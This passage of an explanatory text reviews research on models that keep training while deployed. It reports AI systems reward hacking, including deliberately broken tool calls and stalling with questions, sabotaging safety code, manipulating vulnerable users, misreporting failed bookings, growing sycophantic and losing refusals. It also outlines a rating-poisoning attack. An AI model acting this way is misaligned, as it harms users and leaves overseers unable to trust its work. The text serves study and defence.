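The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage comes from the data, not the algorithm. Training only on the model's successes also protected older abilities about as well as GRPO did. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites separate work that also attributes reinforcement learning's robustness to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty.

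This is encouraging for self-improvement loops, which train on the model's own outputs. It also suggests a drawback to training on corrections from a clerk or a stronger model when they are very different from anything the assistant would have written. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested only single training runs on models of moderate size, and they didn't test online methods that use older outputs, as many deployed loops do.

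### Forgetting within the same task

During on-policy training, a model can also lose abilities it gained earlier in the same training. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, ran GRPO on fixed sets of problems and tracked how often the model solved each one. They measured how far the success rate had risen at its peak, then subtracted how far it had since fallen. By this measure, a model with 8 billion weights gained 28.2 percentage points on maths but lost 17.5, so its accuracy rose by only 10.7. A user who tracked only accuracy would see steady improvement and miss the loss.

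A model can become narrower or worse because its own progress changes what it trains on. With GRPO, a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It therefore gets no more training on problems it has mastered, while training continues to change it, and it can't relearn any problem it has started to fail every time.

To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the attempts that GRPO had rewarded and used them for ordinary fine-tuning, once in their original order and once shuffled. A model with 3 billion weights lost 12.4 points on programming problems with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The examples were identical, so the order must have caused the difference.

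A live loop can *replay* old examples, though it can't shuffle in future ones. Shen and colleagues added a small amount of training on past successes to each GRPO update, favouring problems that the model rarely solved. With replay, the 8-billion-weight model's peak gain was smaller, at 22.1 points, but it lost only 4.5 points, and its final accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 34.4% without replay. Replay reduced the losses in seven of eight combinations of model and task, and raised pass@64 in all eight. A KL penalty was less reliable because it protects only what the original model could do, not what the model has learned since.

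The refund shop's assistant would be especially prone to seasonal forgetting. It may learn in January to handle unwanted Christmas presents, then get no such requests for eleven months. Replaying last January's drafts would help, but it could also teach the assistant last January's refund rules. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which the latest checkpoint answers the old requests again and the program keeps only the answers that score well. If the shop scored them by its current rules, the assistant could keep the skill without relearning the old rules.

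### Becoming less careful

A model can also lose its habit of refusing harmful requests. A loop that rewards completed tasks does nothing to preserve that habit, and tests of task performance won't show the loss.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after they trained on tasks they had generated themselves. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. In another, a model with 70 billion weights learned from planning tasks that the method had generated. Every model did worse on the safety tests after training. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights each, testing them every ten steps, and safety showed a clear downward trend. A third system, which operates a computer, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and started clicking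 on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

The decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Some of the Absolute-Zero models were base models, which had less safe behaviour to lose than a finished assistant. The before-and-after comparison also can't show whether self-generated tasks reduce safety more than the same amount of ordinary training on programming.

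A system can become less safe even when its weights stay fixed. In the largest drop the paper reports, Shao and colleagues gave a coding model with 480 billion weights strategies summarized from its past work, and the share of harmful code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the model to treat these memories only as references raised the figure to 66.9%.

Memory can also make the change more sudden. In a simulated service job, an agent's behavior was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60.

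Later results are similar but less dramatic. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent collected experience from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. The share of attacks that succeeded against it rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. This study also tested memory, not weight training. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%) by agents that had evolved, compared with 833 in the same number of attempts (24%) by agents that had not. Those tests were designed to find situations in which evolution would cause harm, so the rates don't indicate how often an ordinary product would fail.

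This evidence is enough to expect some erosion from weight training, but not to predict how much a particular loop will cause. A loop that trains only on refund drafts might hardly affect how an assistant responds to a request for malware. The shop should care more about the safety behaviour closest to its task, such as refusing to reveal another customer's address. It can include requests for such information in the training data and reward the model for refusing them.

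### When the world changes instead

A model can also get worse at its task without changing, because the conditions around it change. Behdin and colleagues make this their main argument for continual updates, and they distinguish several causes. The environment can change by itself, as when the refund shop switches to a courier that breaks more blenders. The operator's goals can change, as when the shop cuts its refund window to 14 days. Situations can arise that training didn't cover. The system's own actions can also change its environment. For example, if customers discover that the assistant never asks for photos of cheap items, more of them may make false claims.

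This looks much like drift because scores fall in both cases. The shop can tell the two apart by testing an old and a new version of the model on both old and new requests. These invented figures show the percentage of correct drafts, judged by the rules in force when each request arrived.

| | January's requests | June's requests |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 90 | 78 |
| June's model | 84 | 88 |

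January's model scores 12 points lower on June's requests than on January's. Its weights are the same, so the requests or the rules must have changed. June's model has adapted to those changes, but it scores 6 points lower than January's model on January's requests. Some of that loss may be harmless, if it comes from the model no longer following the old refund window, but the rest is forgetting.

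Behdin and colleagues' best example of a changing world is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using reinforcement learning to update its system for matching drivers with riders while it was in use. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches possible next. Demand also varies with time of day, season and one-off events such as concerts. The system brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year. Lyft's team attributed the improvement to the system's ability to adapt, but also found it hard to trust an algorithm that could update itself.

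The argument shows that a deployed system often needs updating, but not that it needs to train on its own outputs. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that periodic retraining is also a form of adaptation, but object that people decide when it happens and that performance falls in the meantime. For a change like the shorter refund window, the shop can edit the assistant's instructions, which Lyft couldn't do with its matching system.

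Newly scored work is more valuable for changes that nobody has announced. If a new kind of false claim appears in June, the shop's staff may need to see dozens of cases before they can write a rule for it. A loop could start learning from their decisions on those cases before the rule exists.

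## How does a model learn to cheat the reward?

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what the operator wanted it to measure. A model can learn to do this without intending to, because training makes highly scored behaviour more probable, however it earned the score. Reward hacking is harder to notice than most drift because the operator's main score goes up while the work gets worse.

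### Why the score and the goal come apart

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between an output's true value and its measured reward the *proxy gap*:

gap(x, y) = r_true(x, y) − r_proxy(x, y)

Training uses only r_proxy, so it raises the probability of both good outputs and those that r_proxy overrates. The overrated outputs matter more as training continues. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

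Random error in the score is the milder problem. Suppose the refund clerk's score for a draft is its true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and both follow Gaussian distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality is then

average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

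where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, a draft that scores two points above average is only one point better on average. Half of the apparent improvement is luck, but choosing higher scores still never makes the drafts worse.

Quality can fall when training leads a model to produce outputs unlike those its reward model was trained on. In the shop's early logs, longer drafts may be better because they include more of the facts. A reward model trained on those logs will score longer drafts higher, so the assistant will start to write drafts longer than any in the logs, even though the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error caused most of the decline they measured.

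Wang and colleagues treat surface features, such as length, as the simplest thing to exploit. A model can also invent reasoning to justify a guessed answer, exploit the biases of a model judge, or tamper with the tests and logs that produce the score. Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to move towards the later methods in this list. If the shop rewards closed tickets and lets the assistant close them itself, though, even a weak model can tamper with its score.

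### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as training pushes harder on an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then trained a language model against a smaller reward model and used the large one to measure its true quality. For reinforcement learning, the results followed

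R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in true quality, log is the natural logarithm, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger β makes quality fall off sooner.

The peak is where the slope of the curve, α − β log d − β, equals zero. That gives

d_peak = e^(α/β − 1)

and a gain at the peak of β · d_peak. The whole gain disappears at e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the starting model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5:

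| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 (the peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10.0 | 100 | −1.51 |

The proxy reward keeps rising after the model passes the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline. Larger reward models and more labels made the decline less severe. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the best quality available at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

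Their formula also suggests that a live loop has an advantage because it keeps collecting fresh feedback. If the operator retrains the reward model at the start of each of k equal stages, the gain rises by β · d · log k. In the example above, four stages would add about 3.5 at a distance of 5. Gao and colleagues derived this result from the curve by assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add across stages, but they didn't test it.

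New feedback also can't correct mistakes that the people giving it keep making. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the same people had judged the hand again from the same camera angle, they would presumably have given it the same reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that learn directly from people's preferences, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Correcting for response length didn't stop the decline either.

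Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of feedback. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the operator allows and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, the feedback can't support any further gain, and more training risks making the model worse. If the refund shop had 3,500 comparisons, log M would be about 8.2. Ten times as many would raise it to 10.5, which increases the best achievable gain by only about 13%, leaving aside the constants in the full formula.

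They tested the dependence on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The formula fitted well, but for the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M. They also selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a new model on the reward. The exact formula may therefore change, but the evidence that extra feedback brings slowly diminishing returns is strong.

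These smooth curves describe a reward that gradually becomes less accurate. A loophole can work much more suddenly, as Cursor found.

### Two exploits in live training

One exploit was Composer's deliberate use of invalid tool calls, which Cursor was leaving out of the training data. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success at some task. A genuine attempt is then worth

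0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average, while a discarded call is worth 0. Breaking the call is the better choice here, and on every other task where the chance of success is below 50%.

Broken calls became more common even though training never directly rewarded them. Each failure made a genuine attempt at that kind of task less probable, and because a model's probabilities have to add up to 1, some of the lost probability went to broken calls.

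Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call receives the same −1 reward as a failed attempt, a genuine attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success. A weaker penalty would only have reduced the problem. At −0.5, breaking the call would still have a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

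In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and nothing penalized it for code it hadn't written. This exploit was harder to fix than the first because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged it from asking too often. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the share.

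Cursor hasn't published the new formula. In the simple example above, a penalty of 0.4 for asking a question would make editing worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above 30%.

A reward of zero for doing nothing works for Tab, because a programmer loses little when the model holds back a weak suggestion. A Composer user has asked for a piece of work, so the same reward would create a loophole by letting the model avoid that work without penalty. The refund shop could easily create a similar loophole. Its assistant could learn to abandon difficult complaints if the shop left unfinished drafts out of the training data, or to ask every customer for a photo if asking carried no penalty.

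### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to detect. The model can exploit a flaw anywhere between data collection and the reward calculation. In a simulation, cheating just raises the model's score, but real users notice when their work isn't done. The researchers therefore see each attempted hack as a way to find a flaw in the training system.

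Simulations have a weakness that live training avoids. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also found ways to cheat on artificial tasks, in one case by reverse engineering.

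But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. Both exploits occurred with real users, under rewards that didn't meet this condition. Cursor discarded the examples with broken tool calls, so any annoyance they caused users had no effect on training. Staff noticed the fall in editing because they were tracking it. In both cases, people had to repair the reward before users' reactions could correct the model.

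Users are most likely to prevent cheating when a fault harms them directly, they notice it before the system calculates the reward, and the reward reflects their reaction. Code that crashes as soon as the programmer runs it meets all three conditions.

Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour, so its reward leaves out most later harm, such as a security hole that nobody finds for three months. Suppose a shortcut pleases the user and earns a reward of +1, but one time in ten it causes a failure a month later that should count as −20. Its true average value is 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1, but the loop trains on +1 every time.

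The harm can also fall on someone other than the user. A programmer may accept code that works but is hard to read, leaving a colleague to maintain it. If the refund assistant skips a fraud check, the customer gets a quick refund and the clerk closes a ticket, but the shop's owner loses money. Some unhappy users leave without complaining, and their silence counts in the model's favour if success is measured by how few users send dissatisfied follow-ups. Others misjudge the work and approve it, particularly when the model flatters them.

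Relying on users to find the hacks also exposes those users to failed attempts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer, points out that a failed attempt in a simulation wastes some computing time, while a failed live attempt gives a real person a bad experience. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Cursor's claim. Users help expose faults that are quick and obvious, if someone is looking for them.

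### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat at one task may also start to misbehave at others. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training causes harmful behaviour in a wide range of situations.

The best-known evidence that reward hacking can cause misalignment comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They told a model, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, about several ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked.

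The model's behaviour in other tests became worse at about the same time as it learned to cheat, in ways that had not earned a reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned with its developers' wishes than it was. In a test where it was asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies. The first was to prevent the model from learning to cheat. The second was to include a wider variety of situations in safety training, since training only on ordinary chats left the model misbehaving in tasks where it used tools. The third was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but the cheating no longer goes against its instructions, so training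 is less likely to make it dishonest in general.

Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found that most of the open models they tested learned to cheat, but other misbehaviour varied greatly between models and runs. In the worst runs where the prompt described the cheats, the rate of other misbehaviour averaged only about 4% to 6% across their tests. Inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B have also learned many different coding cheats and used them on new tasks, but showed almost no wider misbehaviour.

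Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass, and described two cheats in the prompt. They then measured misbehaviour on a combined scale that included whether the model would frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Five cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

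Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then praised reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. An operator therefore can't rely on what a model says about cheating to predict how learning to cheat will change it.

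Some apparent fixes only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless chat and deliberately insecure code. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, either normally or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful or dishonest answers.

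| Model | Share of insecure code | Normal questions | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| | 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| | 90% | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

Further training on 10,000 harmless examples didn't fully remove the effect. After training with inoculation prompts, a prompt of the same form could still set off the misbehaviour, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when models trained on their own outputs, as they do in a self-improvement loop, but it didn't disappear. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they show what could go wrong in a loop more than how often it does.

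*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating a model learns during supervised fine-tuning can become much more common under later reinforcement learning and carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. An operator who starts by training a model to imitate the highest-scoring outputs should therefore check them for cheats before training on them.

The danger for a narrow product is real but probably smaller than Anthropic's result suggests. Most of these experiments taught the model how to cheat and then heavily rewarded the cheating. Neither of Composer's exploits is known to have affected its behaviour elsewhere. Closing a loophole early is still the safest remedy, because it prevents both the cheating and anything that might follow from it.

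### Finding the cheats

Operators can have another model read the rollouts and look for cheating. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using 517 records of coding work, just over half of which contained a hack. In one hack, the model raised a time limit instead of making the code faster. Claude generated the records, and three software engineers checked them.

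GPT-5.2, the best judge available in January 2026, scored 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it compared several. The score is a form of F1, which penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms. Newer models would probably do better. Judges had more trouble with hacks that required understanding the code's purpose than with those visible in its form, while people handled both kinds well.

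Hacks were easier to spot when more of the records in a group were honest. The refund shop could easily do something similar by giving its judge ten of the day's drafts together and asking which ones look out of place. But if most of the drafts already use the same trick, the honest ones will look out of place.

Another approach is to estimate the reward that training instilled in the model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a scoring model to pick out a reply the model gave after training from several it gave before. This scoring model serves as the estimate. Another network breaks its score down into features, such as one that responds to length, and the method flags features that contribute unusually strongly to the scores of known hacks. The operator can then retrain the model on a score that omits or penalizes those features.

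The estimated reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward, and the method identified hacking features with more than 90% precision. Retraining significantly reduced the hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their previous level. But the tests covered familiar faults, such as padding answers and refusing harmless requests, and the method needs examples of a hack to find the features behind it. It could have helped Cursor remove the broken tool calls only after someone had noticed them.

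### Making cheating harder to learn

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent unknown hacks by limiting how training can change the weights. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the few main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. An update that teaches the model to cheat will often point in other directions, so this restriction removes much of it.

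Tests of the method used a model with 3 billion weights and maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps as the model learned to exploit the loophole. The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

| Training | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
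|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two older methods, which make training less sensitive to small changes in the weights, delayed the collapse but also ended at 0. The restricted versions kept almost all of their peak performance, the strongest result of any training remedy here. This result is preliminary because it comes from one small model with one kind of loophole.

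The restriction limits useful learning as well as cheating. Deng and colleagues found that allowing more directions gave the model more room to improve but weakened the protection. The refund shop could use requests that a supervisor has already decided as its clean examples. But if a new kind of complaint required a skill that those examples didn't teach, the assistant might not be able to learn it until the shop added new examples and recalculated the directions.

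## What happens when users' approval is the reward?

If an operator uses people's approval as the reward, measured by ratings, votes or purchases, the model can earn more of it by doing better work or by making people think better of the same work. It can flatter them, hide a failure, or talk them out of wanting something it couldn't deliver. A test suite's results, by contrast, don't depend on how persuasively the model describes its code.

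Paid raters and model judges can be swayed too, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. But the model can often learn a lot about a user from their messages, and it usually knows nothing about a paid rater. Users may also approve of a bad reply because it flatters them or because they can't see its faults yet, as when the refund shop's assistant promises $40 and the payment later fails.

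*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on people's preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among a model's high-reward replies than among all its replies. Suppose 100 customers wrongly insist that a shop's refund window is 60 days. The assistant agrees with 20 of them and corrects the other 80. Customers approve 40 replies, 12 of which agreed with them. Most of the approved replies are corrections, but 30% of them agree with the customer, compared with 20% of all replies, so a model trained on the approved replies will agree more often.

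The paper's proposed remedy is to consider only policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, and pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. The operator would still need a way to recognize sycophancy.

Researchers disagree about whether models are sycophantic before this kind of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found sycophancy in models without this training, and a later attempt that failed to reproduce the result on OpenAI's base models.

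### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also introduced fresher data and changed how memory was used. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The ratings probably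 contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

The update passed its automated tests, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well.

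Some expert testers who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impressions and released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

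OpenAI then promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It kept using ratings, which it still described as often useful. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

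### Singling out the people who can be swayed

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people saw it. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to mislead only a few users. They simulated the complete loop, starting with a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights that had already been through safety training. Other models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then used the updated model in the next round.

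| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A question reveals the user's opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

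The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family with up to 27 billion weights.

In those tests, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some users were easy to manipulate. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else properly. It could still identify them when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

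Some invented rewards show why such a small group can matter.

| Model's behaviour | Reward from independent users (98%) | Reward from vulnerable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.592 |
| Encourages everyone | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.960 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.608 |

Targeting the vulnerable users raises the average reward by less than 3%, which an operator might not notice. But training changes how the model responds in each kind of situation, and in conversations with vulnerable users, encouragement receives five times as much reward as honesty.

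Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. It had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even at up to 75% of the mix, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. An operator who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers also used GPT-4o Mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the therapy and politics settings the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. That is harder to catch, because travellers eventually discover that a booking was never made but may never suspect that they were talked out of making one.

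Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. A judge that read conversations like those used in training could recognize the blatant cases but often missed the subtle ones. Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much either, because when the researchers had it reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

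No real people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, especially in the advice setting. The experiment shows that a loop can learn this kind of targeting, but not how often that would happen in a real product. The booking result is the most relevant to a business like the refund shop, because it requires only that customers can't see whether a payment went through, not that they are gullible.

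### Training for sales, votes and attention

Sellers and politicians need approval from people who are choosing between rivals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion weights each to write sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o Mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between the two, and the model trained on the majority's favourite. In the version of the training shown below, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Its instructions included staying truthful.

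The table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the others).

| Task | Model | Contests won (%) | Deceptive before (%) | Deceptive after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
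| | Llama | 55.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 54.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 52.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One of those posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of at least 78.

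El and Zou's figures suggest that most of the competitive success came from something other than deception, although they describe a trade-off between the two. In sales, Llama's win rate was 5.9 percentage points above an even split, while the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, deception would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, a seller could probably penalize false claims and keep nearly all of the gain.

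Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. They could not buy the product and discover that a claim was false. El and Zou suggest that real users who can check claims might punish invented claims, which would reduce the problem.

The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, income and education instead of by biography, training still made the messages more popular. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% relative to the untrained models, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

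Later experiments have had mixed results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained to get the best price for itself bargained harder and less honestly, despite a KL penalty and although nothing in the reward favoured deception. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a short run of 50 GRPO steps moved the rate of deception by only 2 points in whichever direction the researchers rewarded, too little to distinguish from chance. In the same paper, fine-tuning on examples selected for honest outcomes made the model lie less often. Rewarding success with an audience therefore seems able to make a model less honest, but the effect is often small and an operator can train against it.

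### Poisoned ratings

Some users give misleading ratings on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user with only a chat window and rating buttons could change a model's answers for everyone. The model writes every reply, so the attacker can't write the training examples directly. But the attacker can word requests so that the model sometimes states a chosen falsehood, then approve only those replies. If the operator trains the model on the ratings, the model becomes more likely to state the falsehood, even when other people ask ordinary questions.

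In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

A large number of honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happens because the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

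The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model usually gave the answer it had learned before the attack, and even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as just 200 poisoned examples led the model to skip a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. The model could already write such code, so training only had to make it do so regularly. These results come from small open models, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

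Hillel and colleagues call for defences but don't test any. One obvious defence is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 examples. The operator can also exclude conversations in which the user dictated the reply, and check facts and code independently before training on them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) aims to make the training itself less sensitive to false ratings. Adding honest data may not be enough, because it failed to stop malicious selection in the earlier experiment with images of aeroplanes.

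The refund shop needs to be especially careful because its customers can profit from corrupting the assistant. If customers' ratings were the reward, a group of fraudsters could give a good rating to every refund granted without a photo. Two hundred such ratings would cover less than 6% of a week's drafts. The clerk's verdicts are much harder to corrupt this way.

### What Tay learned from

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, is a poor precedent for *LLM Hypnosis* because it had no known reward based on users' approval. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours because it was posting racist and abusive messages, and people often cite it as an early example of poisoned training.

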